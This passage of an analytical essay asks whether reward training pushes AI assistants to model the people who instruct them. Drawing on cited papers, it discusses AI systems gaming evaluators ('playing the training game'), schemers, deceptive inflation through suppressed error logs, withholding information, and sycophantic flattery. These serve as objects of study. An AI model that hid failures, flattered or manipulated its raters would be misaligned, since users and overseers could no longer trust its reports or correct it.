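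The analyst's reaction needs separate treatment because it comes after the reply, so the assistant can't observe it first. Everitt and colleagues define value of information only for variables that the decision doesn't affect. For variables it does affect, they ask whether a system could raise its score by way of the variable, and call this an instrumental control incentive. A diagram allows one exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the score. In their example, a recommender system is rewarded for clicks. Its posts affect users' opinions, which affect clicks, so it may gain by changing those opinions. An approval reward creates the same kind of path, from the reply through the analyst's reaction to the score, but a reward based on a row count creates no such path through her.

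### Does general competence require a model of the instructor?

The second premise would need less support if every sufficiently capable agent had to model its surroundings, including its instructors. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves something close to this for simple environments with a finite number of states, where the agent sees the current state in full and can reach any state from any other. In these environments, the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$ never changes.

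The agent's goals are sequences of subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The number of subgoals is the goal's depth. Suppose that for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The theorem then shows that anyone who can query the agent's choices can work out an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

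$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\left(1-P_{ss'}(a)\right)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Imagine a server that answers each request with some unknown probability. The agent can press a left button, which wins if the server answers at most $k$ of the next 20 requests, or a right button, which wins if it answers more than $k$. A competent agent presses the right button when $k$ is small and switches to the left as $k$ grows. If it switches at around 7, its behaviour fits a probability of about 7 in 20, or 0.35. An observer can recover this estimate from the agent's choices even if the agent never wrote it down.

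For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the bound on the error is about 0.11 at depth 51 and 0.03 at depth 501. Agents therefore need an accurate model to achieve long and complicated goals. But for a transition with probability 0.01, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability. Richens and colleagues point out that agents with limited horizons need not learn about rare events. They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error.

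The theorem covers only the states and transitions that the agent's goals involve, so it doesn't always imply a model of the analyst. If the environment consists of the script, the log and the database, a competent agent has to contain a model of those, but not of the analyst. If she has to approve a change halfway through or supply a password, her responses are among the transitions, and an agent that succeeds at many long tasks of this sort has to contain a model of how she responds. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. Because the theorem applies to the instructor only where success depends on her, it can't establish the first premise, only show how much follows when that premise is true.

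The analyst's beliefs and moods are hidden, which raises a further difficulty. Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent sees everything, and said it was unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to hidden states and to agents that act partly at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half. However, the goals in that proof refer to the hidden states. Cifuentes acknowledges that when goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. The analyst's clicks are observable, so an assistant that aims for clicks may need to predict which replies she will click on but not to model the mood behind them, though this would make it no safer for her.

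Another result in the original paper limits the argument. An agent can be optimal for goals it must reach immediately after its first action even if nobody can recover the transition probabilities from its policy. An assistant that writes one reply and receives one score looks more like this agent than like one that pursues a long project. The theorem therefore gives little support to the case for drift in single replies, which has to rest on the gain in score, as in the mood example. An assistant that works with the analyst for weeks comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions.

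### Does training find the policy that scores higher?

The arithmetic so far concerns only the best available policy. Alignment researchers have disagreed for years about whether training arrives at that policy.

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra argued that training on human feedback would lead an AI system to model the people giving it. She imagines a company that trains a very capable model, Alex, on a wide range of tasks, with people judging much of its work and only basic safety measures in place. Training gives Alex plenty of evidence about those people, including what they look for, what they fail to understand and which biases they have. Because they make mistakes, some dishonest answers score higher than honest ones. She suggests that if the medieval Catholic Church had trained Alex, Alex would have earned more reward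 by keeping quiet about heliocentrism. She expects Alex to end up "playing the training game", which means making its behaviour look as desirable as possible and knowingly disregarding what people intended whenever that earns more reward.

Cotra thinks that the obvious remedies would mostly change what kind of manipulation is rewarded. If the company hires more careful evaluators, for example, Alex then has an incentive to manipulate those evaluators. An honest policy can at best get as much reward as a dishonest one, and only if training contains no situation in which Alex could detect that dishonesty would get more. Some people think that training might naturally favour honest policies anyway. Cotra replies that it would be dangerous to bet on a training method being strong enough to produce a transformative model but too weak to find a strategy that consistently gets more reward.

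Her argument is persuasive about which behaviour scores highest. It is weaker on whether training would produce that behaviour, since the average score lost through honesty can be tiny. If an honest answer earned 0.4 instead of 0.8 on 2% of tasks and matched the dishonest one on the rest, honesty would lower the average score by 0.008. Training also can't reinforce a response that the model never tries. Suppose an assistant writes the reassuring report to a stressed analyst once in 100 attempts. With eight attempts per prompt, about 7.7% of groups of eight will contain at least one such report, which training can reinforce. If the assistant writes one only once in a million attempts, about one group in 125,000 will contain one.

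If the assistant tries both kinds of report, the update described in the background section could produce the split without any plan to win approval. When the analyst is stressed, reassuring reports score above their group's average more often, so training makes them more likely after messages like hers. When she is calm, candid reports do better. If the network can't tell the two kinds of message apart, both updates act on the same habit, and training favours candid reports, which score 0.84 against 0.80. If it can, it learns a separate habit for each kind of message. Language models have read an enormous amount of text by both stressed and calm people, so they can probably tell the messages apart easily.

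In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues against a stronger claim, that such training produces a system which mainly aims at reward. He calls a system a reward optimizer if it would reliably rather get the reward with the task undone than complete the task unrewarded. In one of his examples, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, which were about recognising and moving rubbish. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no particular reason to seize the button, because training never strengthened any computations about it.

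Turner argues that it is invalid to infer that a system selected for reward will optimise reward, since evolution selected animals for genetic fitness without producing animals that optimise for it. Selecting for reward selects equally strongly for whatever goes along with reward. If a robot earns reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. He adds that theorems that guarantee an agent will learn the best policy assume more exploration than any real agent could survive.

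Turner's argument counts strongly against the idea that the assistant must come to care about approval, but much less against the premise that training finds policies that use facts about the instructor. In the mood case, leaving out bad news when the message is full of typing errors is correlated with reward, so training can strengthen that habit directly. The argument gives reason to expect the assistant not to learn the habit only where a policy that ignores the instructor's mood earns as much reward, and here such a policy earns 0.08 less.

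He limited his claims to methods that adjust a policy directly from its scores, and wrote that he had not yet tried to analyse a language model already trained on text. The second limit matters because his robot has no thoughts about the button early in training, whereas a language model has been trained on text about raters, approval and reward before reinforcement learning starts. Reinforcement learning could then strengthen thoughts about them if those thoughts occur and precede high scores. Turner also allowed that in a broad curriculum, many tasks might strengthen reward-directed thinking, while only one task would strengthen a habit specific to it. A general skill at predicting raters would have the same advantage over a separate trick for each kind of report.

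The behavioral selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2025, helps to separate behaviour from motive. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that the model is a way to work out which "cognitive patterns" inside an AI do most, through their actions in training, to cause their own selection. It describes three candidates. Fitness-seekers aim at being selected, or at something close to that, such as reward. Schemers want influence after training to serve some other long-term goal. Kludges are collections of narrower aims that happened to do well in training, such as telling users what they like to hear.

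If training selects most strongly for one behaviour, all three will show it. Each would send the reassuring report to the stressed analyst and earn 0.92. They would differ later, for example if the assistant learned that nobody would rate a conversation. A system that wanted only reward would then have no reason to spare her feelings, while a kludge would probably keep leaving out the bad news from habit. The follow-up acknowledges that the model omits how an AI's own reflection might change its motives, and that this reflection might turn out to be their main cause.

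A collection of crude heuristics is enough to produce drift towards modelling the instructor, without any particular motive. It seems plausible that training finds such policies wherever they steadily improve the score, the model sometimes tries them, and the messages contain usable clues about the instructor. Cotra describes a system that studies its evaluators and plans around them, which requires much more. Turner gives good reasons not to infer from the score alone that training will produce such a system.

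### What a cost would have to do

Even if training could find a policy, the policy's drawbacks may outweigh its benefit. Reading earlier messages takes computation, and moving away from the reference model incurs a penalty. If the drawbacks of using her typing errors were equivalent to losing 0.06 in score, they would outweigh the gain of 0.052, though direct knowledge of her mood would still give a net gain. A later section discusses how large such drawbacks actually are.

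The gain is also limited. With scores between 0 and 1, an assistant that already earns 0.92 can gain at most another 0.08 from knowing more about the analyst, so a modest penalty could stop the drift well before the assistant had a detailed picture of her. However, if the penalty were the same for every fact, one high enough to stop the assistant from using her mood would also stop it from using her knowledge of the file format, and eight more people in every hundred would get the wrong file. To keep the useful inference and discourage the harmful one, a developer needs a penalty that depends on what the assistant does with the fact.

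## Why working out the goal can require the instructor's beliefs

A score can reward a system for modelling the instructor in more detail even when the score doesn't depend on anyone's approval. In the file-format case, the assistant gained 0.08 by knowing whether the analyst had heard about her company's change, although the score measured only whether she got the file she wanted. Those numbers were invented, but research on language, human judgement and coding agents gives a better idea of when real instructions require this kind of knowledge, and how much of it a system needs to follow them.

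### What the speaker has seen

Suppose three regional managers receive the export, and the analyst writes, "Some of the managers want the new format. Switch off the old one if nobody needs it." "Some" would be true even if all three wanted the new format, but people usually take it to mean "not all", an inference linguists call an implicature. The inference is justified here only if the analyst has asked all three managers. If she has asked just one, she could not honestly have written "all", so "some" is weak evidence about the other two.

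Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, turned this reasoning into a mathematical model. Let $s$ be the number of managers who want the new format, $w$ the analyst's words and $a$ the number of managers she has asked. The listener reasons backwards from the words:

$$P_{\text{listener}}(s \mid w, a) \propto P_{\text{speaker}}(w \mid s, a)\,P(s).$$

The speaker has made some observation $o$, such as one manager's answer, and tends to choose the words that would tell a literal-minded listener most:

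$$P_{\text{speaker}}(w \mid o, a) \propto \exp\left(\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s \mid o, a}\left[\ln P_{\text{lex}}(s \mid w)\right]\right).$$

Here $P_{\text{lex}}(s \mid w)$ is the probability the literal-minded listener gives $s$ after hearing $w$, and $\alpha$ measures how consistently the speaker picks the most informative words. The speaker never uses a word that could be false, given what she knows, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

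The arithmetic is easy if $\alpha = 1$, the only words are "none", "some" and "all", and every value of $s$ from 0 to 3 is equally likely beforehand (these settings are illustrative). Suppose the analyst has asked everyone. If all three managers want the new format, "all" has weight 1 and "some" has weight 1/3, so she writes "some" a quarter of the time. If one or two want it, she always writes "some". The probability that all three want it, given that she wrote "some", is therefore

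$$\frac{1/4}{1 + 1 + 1/4} = \frac{1}{9}.$$

If she has asked only one manager, she writes "some" whenever that manager wants the new format. The chance of this is 1/3, 2/3 or 1 when one, two or three managers want it, so the probability that all three do rises to 1/2. If she has asked two, that probability is 3/8.

With these numbers, the assistant can't do better than to leave the old format running, whatever the analyst knows, so working out what she knows wouldn't raise its score. But suppose each manager independently wants the new format with probability 0.8. The three probabilities are then about 0.21, 0.64 and 0.53, and the assistant should switch the old format off unless she has asked everyone. If half of analysts ask one manager and half ask all three, an assistant that can tell which kind of analyst wrote "some" makes the right choice about 70% of the time, compared with about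 55% for one that can't. The score depends only on whether somebody still needs the old format, not on anyone's approval.

People do interpret "some" in roughly this way. Goodman and Stuhlmüller told 50 participants that letters to Laura's company almost always have checks inside and that she had received three letters. Laura then said how many letters she had looked at, and that some of them had checks inside. Participants divided $100 among the possible numbers of letters with checks. When she had looked at all three letters, they bet much less on three checks than on two. When she had looked at only one or two, the implicature that not all three had checks disappeared. In a second experiment, Laura gave a number instead of saying "some". When she had looked at two letters and said that one had a check, participants bet less on three checks than on one, but not reliably less on two than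 on one.

These comparisons leave out trials in which participants doubted the premise, for instance because they thought Laura might know about the other letters some other way. An extended model that allowed for such doubts fitted the full data about as well. Laura also told participants exactly how much she had seen. If an analyst in a hurry doesn't do this, the assistant would have to estimate what the analyst knows from other clues.

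### Beliefs and goals from the same request

Sometimes a request is evidence about a goal and a belief at once. Suppose March's orders used to be in folder A and April's in folder B, until a colleague swapped them. The analyst writes, "Fix the file in folder A." Either she wants April's file and has heard about the swap, or she wants March's and hasn't. With $g$ for her goal, $b$ for her belief about the folders and $u$ for her request,

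$$P(g, b \mid u) \propto P(u \mid g, b)\,P(g)\,P(b).$$

If she is equally likely to need either month and there is an 80% chance that she hasn't heard about the swap, she wants March's file with probability 0.8. An assistant that considered only where the files really are would repair April's and be wrong four times out of five. Now suppose her calendar makes it 90% likely that she needs April's orders. The weight is $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$ for the explanation that she wants March's file and hasn't heard, and $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$ for the explanation that she wants April's and has heard. The probability that she wants April's file is now about 0.69. The evidence about her goal has also raised the probability that she has heard about the swap, from 0.2 to about 0.69.

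Psychologists have modelled how people make this kind of joint inference. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) models how people attribute beliefs and desires together, and *The Development of Joint Belief-Desire Inferences* (Richardson, Baker and colleagues) summarises the finding that adults infer both from the path a person takes. A later model, in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017), adds what the person can perceive. It runs AI methods for rational planning in reverse, starting with a person's movement and inferring the mental states that would have produced it. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same approach to explain how people understand statements about what someone else believes.

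For the swapped folders, a record of where the analyst last saw each file would be enough, like the one in Butterfill and Apperly's minimal theory of mind. Keeping it would still break the representation limit, but not the use limit.

### Why behaviour alone does not fix the goal

All of these inferences assume that people act fairly sensibly on what they believe. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a system could not learn this assumption by watching people, however long it watched.

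A person can be described by a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. Together they produce her policy, $p(R) = \pi$. An observer who sees only $\pi$ has to infer both $R$ and $p$. But for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output $\pi$. More observation doesn't help, since this is true even if the observer already knows the policy perfectly.

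In the export example, the analyst has only ever looked at the first screen of rows. She may want complete files and wrongly think a glance is enough to check them. She may not care about the later rows. She may even want files with gaps and be extremely bad at getting them. All three explanations fit her behaviour, but the file that would meet her goal depends on which one is true.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably pick out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward. By this measure, some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that a person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward gives an explanation about as simple as the original, but with the opposite wants. They also conjecture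 that the sensible explanation is much more complicated than these, because a full account of a person's biases has to specify how strong each one is and explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They argue that humans must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about one another's mistakes. Giving instructions in words doesn't avoid the problem, because typing "fix the export" is also behaviour, so an assistant still has to assume that people usually ask for something close to what they want.

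So a system that infers goals from behaviour must represent at least a crude model of how people act on their goals, as well as the goal itself. That model can be the same for everyone, though, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it to become a detailed model of this analyst.

Training on a score adds information that behaviour lacks. If a check marks files down for missing rows, an assistant that interprets the analyst's glances as indifference will lose points, so training will favour one that interprets them as a mistake. The assistant can learn from this how people's behaviour relates to their goals, but only for goals that the check measures. Whoever wrote the check had to infer those goals first, and may have got them wrong.

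### A coding agent with a model of its user

The best evidence on how much such modelling can add comes from software engineering. In *ToM-SWE*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired a coding agent, built on the OpenHands platform, with a second agent that only modelled the user. The coding agent could consult the second agent while it worked. After each session, the second agent updated a memory with three levels: the complete past sessions, an analysis of each session and an overall profile of the user. Each analysis covered what the user had wanted, how they seemed to feel and which preferences they had shown.

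The researchers used two benchmarks, each with 500 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. They replaced the full problem descriptions with vaguer requests and had GPT-5 play the user. The simulated user knew the full description, so the agent could ask for what was missing. An agent resolved a task if its code passed the original unit tests, regardless of the user's opinion of the work.

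In the first benchmark, Ambiguous SWE-bench, the simulated user always has the same instructions and there are no past sessions. With Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, the coding agent resolved 51.9% of tasks alone and 63.4% with its partner.

For the second benchmark, Stateful SWE-bench, Zhou and colleagues collected 453 sessions between real developers and coding agents and turned them into 15 developer profiles. Each profile combined a communication style with a set of coding preferences and came with 20 past sessions, which GPT-5 had edited to fit the profile. On this benchmark, the coding agent resolved 18.1% of tasks alone and 59.7% with its partner, according to the abstract and results of the paper's February 2026 version. The introduction to that version gives 13.5% and 57.4% instead. The difference is more than 40 percentage points with either pair of figures.

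The researchers also gave the system to 17 professional developers for three weeks. They accepted 74.1% of its 174 suggestions unchanged and another 12.1% with changes. Many suggestions were modest, such as adding tests for a new function. The developers evidently found the suggestions useful, but the study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the system helped them get more done.

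### Memory or mental modelling?

The partner agent remembers past sessions, summarises them, reasons about the user and gives the coding agent a second opinion. Zhou and colleagues tried to separate some of these functions by testing a coding agent that had no partner but could search the past sessions itself. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, adding this search lowered the share of tasks resolved from 18.7% to 14.4%. In a separate test on 100 tasks, a single agent that did both the coding and the user modelling resolved about 27%.

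Raw memory therefore explains little of the gain, at least for that model, but mental modelling doesn't necessarily explain the rest. The partner always ran on Claude Sonnet 4, so a coding agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet was getting help from a newer model. A separate agent also keeps long histories out of the coding agent's context, where they might distract it. Ambiguous SWE-bench had no history to remember, so the 11.5-point gain there must have come from something else, perhaps reasoning about what the user meant or just a second look at the problem. An equally capable partner that discussed only the code would be a useful comparison.

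The design of the simulated users helps explain the much larger gap on Stateful SWE-bench. One profile describes a developer who answers only the first of several questions, usually in under 15 words, and won't answer any that come after the work has started, so an agent that saves its questions for halfway through will learn nothing from this user. The unit tests don't check whether the agent followed the user's preferences about branch names or comments, so most of the gain probably came from knowing how to get the missing details out of each user. The score therefore depends by design on hidden facts about the instructor, which is the first premise of the argument for drift. The gap might be smaller with real developers, who may be more forgiving.

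The information the partner stores is also fairly ordinary. An example profile in the paper describes a senior backend developer who likes concise replies, wants questions at the start and expects type annotations. These are lasting preferences and habits, the fourth of the seven grades in the earlier table. The session analyses label emotions too, such as frustration or urgency, but the overall comparison can't show whether those labels helped.

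### Asking instead of modelling

If the goal is unclear, the assistant could ask the user. It could also keep a list of preferences she has stated. Either would reduce the need to guess what she is thinking, and would let her see and correct what the assistant believes about her.

Ambiguous SWE-bench is a partial test of this idea. Zhou and colleagues told all their agents to ask for clarification when uncertain, and the simulated user had the answers. The coding agent scored 51.9% with questions allowed, and adding a partner that modelled the user raised that by 11.5 points. So permission to ask was not enough to get the whole gain. But telling an agent to ask questions doesn't make it good at asking them. An agent that reliably noticed what was missing, and asked about that first, might score as well without knowing anything about the user.

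Questions also take the user's time. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes research on weighing the burden of an interruption against the value of what the agent might learn. An assistant that asks the analyst six questions in the twenty minutes before her meeting has not helped her much, even if each answer is useful.

A harder problem is that the instructor may not know the answer. If the assistant asks whether all three managers want the new format and the analyst has spoken to only one, she can at best say that she doesn't know, and the assistant should ask the managers instead. She may also be mistaken. If the assistant asks which program to repair, she will name the spreadsheet program, even though it works properly. The assistant would do better to ask what she needs, such as every order from March by ten o'clock,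 because she can answer that correctly even if she is wrong about what is causing the problem. An assistant that asks about results and looks for causes itself has much less need to model her beliefs.

Asking people to state their preferences is a better substitute for inferring their habits than for inferring their beliefs. *RealSWE* (2026) reports that real coding requests are shorter and more casual than those in benchmarks, and that agents do better when the request states the desired behaviour and the motivation. The analyst could write down once that she always wants the new format and wants any gaps noted. The assistant would then have some of the information in a ToM-SWE profile without inferring it. Giving the coding agent a plain list of each simulated developer's preferences and habits would show how much of the 41.6-point gap such statements could close.

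### Would training take the gain?

Zhou and colleagues added a component to existing models and did not train them to use it. Their results show that a gain is possible, which supports the second premise of the argument for drift, but they do not show that models learn to achieve it through training. Researchers have begun to train agents in settings where such learning could happen. Two projects from 2025 that Zhou and colleagues cite, CollabLLM and UserRL, train language models for extended interaction with users.

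What an agent would learn from such training depends on how the simulated users behave. Suppose a request leaves out three details. The agent passes the unit tests with probability 0.3 if it learns none of them, 0.5 if it learns the most important one and 0.9 if it learns all three. Half the users answer every question, while the other half are terse and refuse to answer anything if the agent asks more than one. An agent that always asks one question succeeds half the time, and one that always asks three succeeds 60% of the time. An agent that can recognise terse users should ask them one question and everyone else three, which gives

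$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.70.$$

Training on the unit tests alone would therefore reward the agent for learning to recognise terse users, and a curt opening message would be an obvious clue. If terse users instead answered the first question and ignored the rest, an agent that always asked all three questions, with the most important first, would also score 0.70, and recognising terse users would no longer improve the score. Small choices in the design of a simulated user can therefore create or remove the reward for modelling people.

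In the version with a gain, the trained agent would break the strict use limit by asking terse users fewer questions. This seems harmless, because it changes only how the agent asks and the user gets working code more often.

There is also evidence that existing training has not achieved such gains. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) placed language models in a simulated house where each agent knew different things and could send only a few messages. The models had to act on what their partners did and did not know. On the hard set of tasks, none of the seven models tested succeeded at any task in all three attempts, although on average they correctly answered 45% of direct questions about their partners' knowledge. In most of the failures the researchers examined, the agents had failed to coordinate, for example because one withheld information its partner needed.

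The comparison has limits. Juneja and colleagues generated the hard tasks mainly from examples that leading models had failed, so low scores were likely. On the standard set, one Gemini model completed 39.2% of its attempts but answered 27.5% of the questions, so the models were not always better at reporting knowledge than at acting on it. Also, the partners were other agents rather than instructors. Still, the results count against the idea that training automatically turns whatever a model can report about other minds into better action.

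The choice of score also affects what training rewards. Zhou and colleagues had the simulated users rate the agents, although these ratings did not affect whether a task counted as resolved. When the Claude Sonnet 4 coding agent worked alone, the simulated users gave it a high rating on 8.8% of the tasks it failed. When it worked with the user-modelling partner, they did so on 21.5% of the tasks it failed. The partner may simply have made the agent more considerate, since the ratings also covered communication and respect for preferences. But a developer who trained on those ratings instead of the unit tests would reward the agent more often for work that failed.

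## When the reward is human approval

When the analyst clicks thumbs-up on the repaired export, she has read a short message and perhaps looked at the first screen of rows, and she trusts that the rest is right. An approval reward therefore depends on what a person believes has happened, so a system can raise it either by doing better work or by making the person think better of the work.

### Rating work that nobody fully sees

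Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, built a mathematical model of this situation. The assistant sees everything that happens, $s$, but the evaluator sees only an observation $o(s)$, such as a log of messages. The true value of what happened is $G(s)$. After seeing the log, the evaluator gives each possible course of events $s'$ a probability $B(s' \mid o(s))$ and judges the result by its expected value under those beliefs:

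$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\,G(s').$$

Given enough comparisons from this evaluator, standard training learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ rather than $G$. The policy that scores highest is then the one whose results look best to her on average, and how good they look depends on what she assumes about the parts she doesn't see.

An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. The assistant has repaired March's export and could also try to rebuild last month's file, an attempt that succeeds half the time. Success is worth 4 to the analyst. Failure is worth −2, because it leaves a damaged file she has to restore. If the assistant suppresses the error message, failure is worth −3, because she doesn't know about the damage. Not trying is worth 0. An attempt is therefore worth $0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times (-2) = 1$ on average with normal error messages, and 0.5 with suppressed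 ones.

The analyst sees a message if the attempt succeeds. If she sees nothing about last month's file, she has to guess whether the assistant failed and hid it or never tried. Let $h$ be the probability she gives to a hidden failure. Silence then looks worth $-3h$ to her, so suppressing errors earns an average score of

$$0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times (-3h) = 2 - 1.5h.$$

Hiding errors scores more than reporting them, which scores 1, whenever $h$ is below two thirds. If the evaluator is fairly trusting, with $h = 0.2$, hiding errors scores 1.7, although it halves the true value of the work. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the policy scores higher than the truly best policy and leads the evaluator to overestimate the results by more. In their example, an assistant installing graphics software can redirect error messages so that they never reach the log.

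A different problem arises when the evaluator underestimates how likely it is that the assistant did work it didn't report. Suppose the assistant can remove duplicate rows from the file. The analyst values this at 4 if it happens quietly, and at 3 if she also has to read a 400-line log before her meeting. If she hears nothing, she thinks there is a probability $d$ that the assistant did the work. Quiet work then looks worth $4d$ to her, so the long log scores higher whenever $d$ is below three quarters. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*. The policy stops the evaluator from underestimating the work, but leaves her worse off than if the assistant had done it quietly. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

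They proved that, in a broad class of cases, the policy that scores best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. These are cases where the same events always produce the same log, the policy that scores best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not score best. The gap between score and value would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, but they consider that unrealistic.

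The theorem describes the best policies, and the experiments used only tiny simulated worlds with a simulated evaluator. The learned behaviour there switched between honest and misleading almost exactly where the theory predicted. Correcting the score for what evaluators can't see would require a model of their beliefs, which Lang and colleagues note can differ from person to person.

### Hiding things from someone whose goals you share

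An assistant may also have reason to limit what a person sees even when it cares only about what she wants. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies assistants that share the person's goals exactly but may not know all of her preferences. An assistant interferes with her observations if it could have given her a more informative view without changing anything else.

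In one example, a person asks for a list of ten versions of a software package. Only some are available, and only some of those will work with the rest of her system. Only the assistant can see which ones work. If it can't message her, it does best by deleting the incompatible versions from the list. In another example, the assistant makes two similar computers look different so that her choice between them will reveal a preference it needs to know later.

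The third reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a command has two possible settings. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show the person a long manual page, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which says only which setting is better. With the summary, the better setting has an expected value of 4. Emmons and colleagues assume that the person chooses the better of two options with probability

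$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \Delta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in value as she sees it and $\beta$ measures how reliably she chooses. With $\beta = 1$, the summary gives her 3.93 on average and the manual gives her 3.86, so the assistant should withhold the manual. But for someone with $\beta = 0.2$, who makes many more mistakes, the same formula gives 2.76 with the summary and 3.08 with the manual. She does better when she can see that a great deal is at stake. An assistant with entirely good intentions would therefore gain by learning how error-prone each person is.

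Emmons and colleagues also show how to remove some of these incentives. The assistant no longer needs to edit the list if it can freely tell the person what it knows, and it no longer needs to disguise the computers if she can also freely tell it her preferences. They still expect interference to matter in practice, because reading messages takes time and people and assistants can misunderstand each other. They prefer the word "interference" to "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. If she knows that it always deletes incompatible versions, she learns more from the shortened list than from the full one.

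### The average rater and the individual

Lang and colleagues assume a single evaluator. Suppose instead that half the analysts are trusting, with $h = 0.2$, and half are suspicious, with $h = 0.9$. An assistant that always reports errors scores 1. One that always hides them scores 1.7 with trusting analysts and 0.65 with suspicious ones, for an average of 1.175. One that hides errors only from trusting analysts scores 1.7 with them and 1 with suspicious ones, for an average of 1.35.

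The assistant can gain the first 0.175 without any information about its analyst, just by learning that raters, on average, don't penalize silence. To gain another 0.175, it has to distinguish trusting analysts from suspicious ones. Both changes are drift, but only the second requires an instructor model, so an assistant that deceives everyone in the same way keeps the use limit.

A finding that approval training makes a system more flattering or less honest is not yet evidence that the system models the people it talks to. Evidence of such modelling has to show that the system treats people differently even when they want the same thing.

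### Training on users' real reactions

Meta has run one of the largest public tests of training on approval from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that people could attach to messages from the company's chatbot. The researchers chose it partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. About 0.1% of messages received a heart, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in their dataset of a million examples. They then trained a reward model to predict whether a response would receive a heart.

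They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. For all three, the helpfulness reward had a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward a weight of 0.3. The weight on the Love reward was 0 for the first, 0.1 for the second and 0.3 for the third. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on the Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
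|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to about 28 more hearts in every 100,000 messages. The models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their replies stayed about the same length. They also asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to end conversations. In the training data, people often gave a heart as they were leaving, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. When a user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn.

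A habit of cheerful goodbyes requires only a crude model of the average rater, because such endings work slightly better than others across millions of people. The reward model was given up to ten turns of conversation before each response, so it could also have learned, and taught the models, that anxious users prefer one tone and busy users another. The number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The models may have learned to detect people's moods, but it is equally possible that the same warm tone pleases people more in those conversations. Han and colleagues did not test how the models responded to different people making the same request, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

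OpenAI had a more public failure with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it trained partly on users' clicks. It soon withdrew the update because, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), the model had become too flattering to be reliable. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) cite OpenAI's account among reports that blame such failures on giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. They add that most such evidence is observational and often doesn't show whether the reward, the training method or both were responsible.

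General flattery also needs only a model of the average rater. If most people click thumbs-up on praise, a system can praise every business plan it reads without knowing anything about the person who wrote it. The GPT-4o case is good evidence that training on approval can make a widely used assistant's advice worse, but only weak evidence that it teaches the assistant to model individual users.

### Agreeing with what the user believes

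Sycophancy in the narrower sense means agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief even when it is wrong. It goes beyond general flattery because the answer depends on what the particular user believes. If one analyst suggests that the spreadsheet program is losing the orders and another suggests that the database is, a sycophantic assistant will agree with both. The analysts have the same goal and differ only in their beliefs, so the assistant has broken the use limit.

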